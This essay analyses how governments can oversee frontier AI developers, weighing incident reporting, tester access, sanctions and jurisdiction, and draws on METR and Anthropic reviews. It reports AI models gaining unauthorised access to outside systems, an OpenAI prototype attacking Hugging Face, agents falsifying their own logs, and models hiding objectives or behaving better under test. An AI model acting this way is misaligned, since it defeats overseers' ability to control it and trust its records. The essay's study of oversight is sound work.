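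A company can easily miss something in its own records, as Anthropic did. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

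Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because an outside review made the company go back through its records. This is a good argument for letting officials ask their own questions, since a company reporting honestly in July would have reported three incidents and considered the matter closed.

LawAI makes the broadest case for this dimension. It calls for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and visibility into how companies use their models internally. Each addresses a different failure. Incident reports could have shortened Australia's wait, investigators could have pressed Anthropic about missing records, and visibility into internal use could have alerted officials to OpenAI's prototype.

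### What a voluntary investigation can establish

The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much such investigations depend on a company's consent. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public.

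The agreed scope also left out the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. A regulator would want to know about all of these before letting OpenAI run another similar test.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and it was unusually open about how this affected its work. It acknowledged that its fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. A state investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.

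OpenAI's cooperation improved the investigation. The researchers had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions about the data and provide a fuller set of transcripts. A company facing a large fine might have been less cooperative and responded through its lawyers.

Legal power would not solve the problem of scale either. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable, to analyse them. Some of OpenAI's agents had worked on ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Officials who demand an agent's logs may therefore have to check whether the agent has tampered with them.

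### Private documents and public reports

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They read the company's internal report but did not test the models.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited abilities and less because of its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

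A government that relied on the public report would have had too much confidence in Anthropic's monitoring. It could have corrected that mistake by demanding the internal version, without hiring any testers. This is direct evidence for compelled information, but the reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight". They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, and everything they read came from Anthropic itself.

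### What testers can and cannot prove

The case for access is that testers can find things a company has missed, as AISI did when it tested Mythos 5. METR (2026) said its broad, deep access to four developers let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

But tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. A tester who gets a model to help design a weapon has proved that it can, but if the model refuses, the tester may just not have found the right question. A model may also behave better when it detects a test.

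Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour alone are unsuitable for verifying claims such as "this model has no hidden objectives". A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same record as one that never had it, so repeating the test would not distinguish them.

They compared the evidence that AI laws and guidelines assume with the access that independent testers can usually get. The two did not fully match in any of their seven main cases. SB 53 did particularly badly because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that independent testers do not ordinarily have. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability.

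Looking inside a model can help because a lie may leave traces there even when the answer reads like an honest one. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that an answer is a lie, and nothing in the text helps them decide. Reading it again leaves the chance at 5%. Now they run a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal states. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe that catches 95% finds nothing, the chance that the answer is a lie becomes

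(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

That would be a large improvement, but probes often fail on lies unlike those they were trained on. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If our testers' probe caught only half of all lies, an answer it didn't flag would still have a 2.6% chance of being false.

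Seth and Sankarapu want developers to extend their voluntary testing agreements so that outsiders can try methods for examining models' internals. They also want laws to limit how much weight officials give to behavioural tests. They do not claim that researchers understand models' internals well enough to close the gap.

### How much access do auditors need?

More access does not always make an audit better. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large a probe it could use. Probe size represented the auditor's computing power.

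| What the auditor wants to know | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer swap in the model's answer to a different question? | Access to internals |
| Is a language model lying? | Access to one layer of its internal states, then more data |

The test for swapped answers is especially relevant to a government that suspects a developer of cheating. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made or how large their probe was.

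Lie-detection probes needed far fewer transcripts when they had access to one of the model's internal layers. The best probes scored 0.92 on average with one layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layer. An auditor with one layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98, and deeper layers added very little for most models.

Officials might therefore get most of the benefit without demanding everything a developer has. They could start with a narrow part of white-box access and ask for more if the first results are unclear. A company worried about its secrets would also be more willing to give access to one layer than to its weights.

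These results are a rough guide at best for frontier models. The first two audits used small programs that sort data into categories, and the third used four open-weight language models. None of the audits measured whether a model could build a weapon or escape from its developer. The results do show that officials should decide what they want to learn before deciding how much access to demand.

### The power to block a model

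Finding a danger is of little use if the developer can ignore it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. He argued that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards.

The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the first three worse. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing-power threshold, and the government would base its decision on the results. The government could run the tests itself or license private organisations to do so.

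Amodei's proposal is the best argument for strong sanctions, but it also shows that such sanctions depend on access. Without the tests, officials would have to act on suspicion, as the Commerce Department may have done two days after Amodei published the essay.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The company has an interest in rules that smaller rivals might struggle to afford. But a high computing threshold would exempt most small developers, and the rules would also bind Anthropic's models. Lawmakers can deal with much of the remaining problem by keeping the tests affordable, which would be better than giving up the power to block a dangerous model.

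A more serious weakness is that the proposal concerns deployment, so a ban would not have stopped OpenAI from running the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The testing duty might cover such a model if it passed the computing threshold, but officials would also need power over internal use, at least to make the company fix its test environment before running the model.

### Access that a company can revoke

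In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic and called on other developers to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check. METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and any authority it had over Anthropic lasted only as long as Anthropic allowed. This is essentially the case for hold. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss a government supervisor for asking questions it dislikes.

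METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026 had the same weakness. According to *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the project, any company could have left silently during the approval stage, and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. The public might then have seen a reassuring study of the remaining companies without knowing that another had withdrawn.

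All four stayed. The objection about independence is too strong if it means that METR can't reach an unwelcome conclusion. In both its October and November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's account of its own risks. METR's work is valuable, but a government can't rely on it continuing.

### Does the answer depend on the danger?

The case for ranking access first is strongest for misuse. The danger from customers usually begins when a developer releases a model, and officials mostly need to know whether it can do something specific, such as help a beginner make a pathogen. Tests are well suited to answering that question, and they matter most for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them after release.

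Even here, one test before release is not enough. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier it uses to limit chemical and biological risks. A safeguard that passes a test in January can fail in March, so officials also need to repeat tests or see records of how safeguards work in practice.

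For loss of control, the case for putting information first is stronger, because a company can lose control of a model while still training or testing it, before officials have any product to examine. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a METR note from January 2025, makes this point. By June 2026 METR favoured periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model at its public release. Its view is unusually persuasive because METR tests models itself and might have been expected to defend the tests it already ran.

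The third danger is that AI systems inside companies will do more and more of the work of building their successors. Their abilities could then improve faster than safety measures, and rival companies would have reason to speed up too. Testing a finished model can measure how well it does research tasks, but can't show how much faster the company is working. To measure that, officials need records of the company's staff, experiments and computing.

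METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier version of Anthropic's argument and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

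The public and private versions of the August report differed here as well. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2 or how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

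Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. A regulator could read the evidence in confidence, which is a strong argument for giving the state a right to information that it doesn't have to publish.

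Blocking a release would do little to slow such a race, because a developer could keep the model off the market and still use it to build the next one. If research speed doubled, officials would also have half as much time to act. A quarterly summary of internal use would cover what used to be six months of progress, and much of it could be out of date by the time officials received it.

### Is the weakest dimension the limit?

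If all four steps have to succeed, the weakest one matters most. Suppose officials have a 30% chance of learning about a danger. If they do, they have a 70% chance of judging it correctly, then an 80% chance of acting in time and a 90% chance of keeping the developer within reach. Their overall chance of success is

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.151, or about 15%.

If a government raises its chance of learning about a danger from 30% to 60%, the overall chance doubles to just over 30%. Perfecting the other three steps while leaving the chance of learning at 30% would bring the overall chance to 30%. A government that rarely hears about dangers would therefore gain slightly more from doubling its chance of hearing about them than from perfecting the other three steps.

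The four dimensions are less strictly linked than the four steps, because access and information can partly replace each other. If a test has a 40% chance of revealing a danger, a company's report has a 50% chance, and the two fail independently, then together they have a 70% chance of revealing it.

| Chance of learning about the danger | Officials can test the model | Officials cannot test it |
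|---|---|---|
| The company must report | 70% | 50% |
| The company need not report | 40% | 0% |

Unreleased models are often in the bottom-right corner today. In practice the chance is above zero, because an employee may speak out or a victim may notice, as Hugging Face did. But officials would then be relying on luck or learning of the danger after it had harmed someone.

Sanctions can also improve information, since a company has more reason to answer carefully if it can be punished for a false answer. And the other dimensions can still be useful when one is missing. AISI can't block a release, but its warnings can help hospitals and banks prepare, and a developer may fix a flaw without being ordered to. A government's lowest score therefore understates its total leverage, though it is a better guide to catastrophic risk than an average.

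### The ranking

For a home state such as the US, where hold is already strong, the evidence best supports this order of priorities:

| Priority | Misuse by customers | Loss of control | Race inside companies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Access | Information | Information | Information |
| Second | Sanctions | Sanctions | Sanctions | Sanctions |
| Third | Information | Access | Access | Access |
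| Fourth | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

Information matters most overall because it is the best way to learn about unreleased models and also helps officials judge a danger. It ranks first only if it covers near misses and internal use and officials have the power to check companies' answers. A duty to file a yearly summary would rank much lower. Access deep enough to inspect a company's systems partly overlaps with the power to check answers, so the boundary between access and information matters less at the top of their scales.

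Sanctions rank second because a company may be least willing to stop when it is racing a competitor, and outside experts can't force it to stop, though they can do some of the testing, as METR does. Access is a close third, and a reader who fears wrongful bans more than delayed ones could reasonably rank it above sanctions.

We are fairly confident that information matters most for loss of control and for a race inside companies, but only moderately confident that it matters most overall. We have little basis for ranking sanctions above access or access above sanctions. The evidence comes from a few incidents in a single year, most of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, and none was a catastrophe. Companies disclosed many of these incidents themselves, so we know least about incidents that a company missed or kept quiet. If there are few of those, compulsory reports would add less than we assumed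 when we ranked information first.

For Britain, exit should rank much higher, because an American developer could avoid a British reporting duty by leaving a fairly small market. A joint demand with the EU or the US would be harder to avoid.
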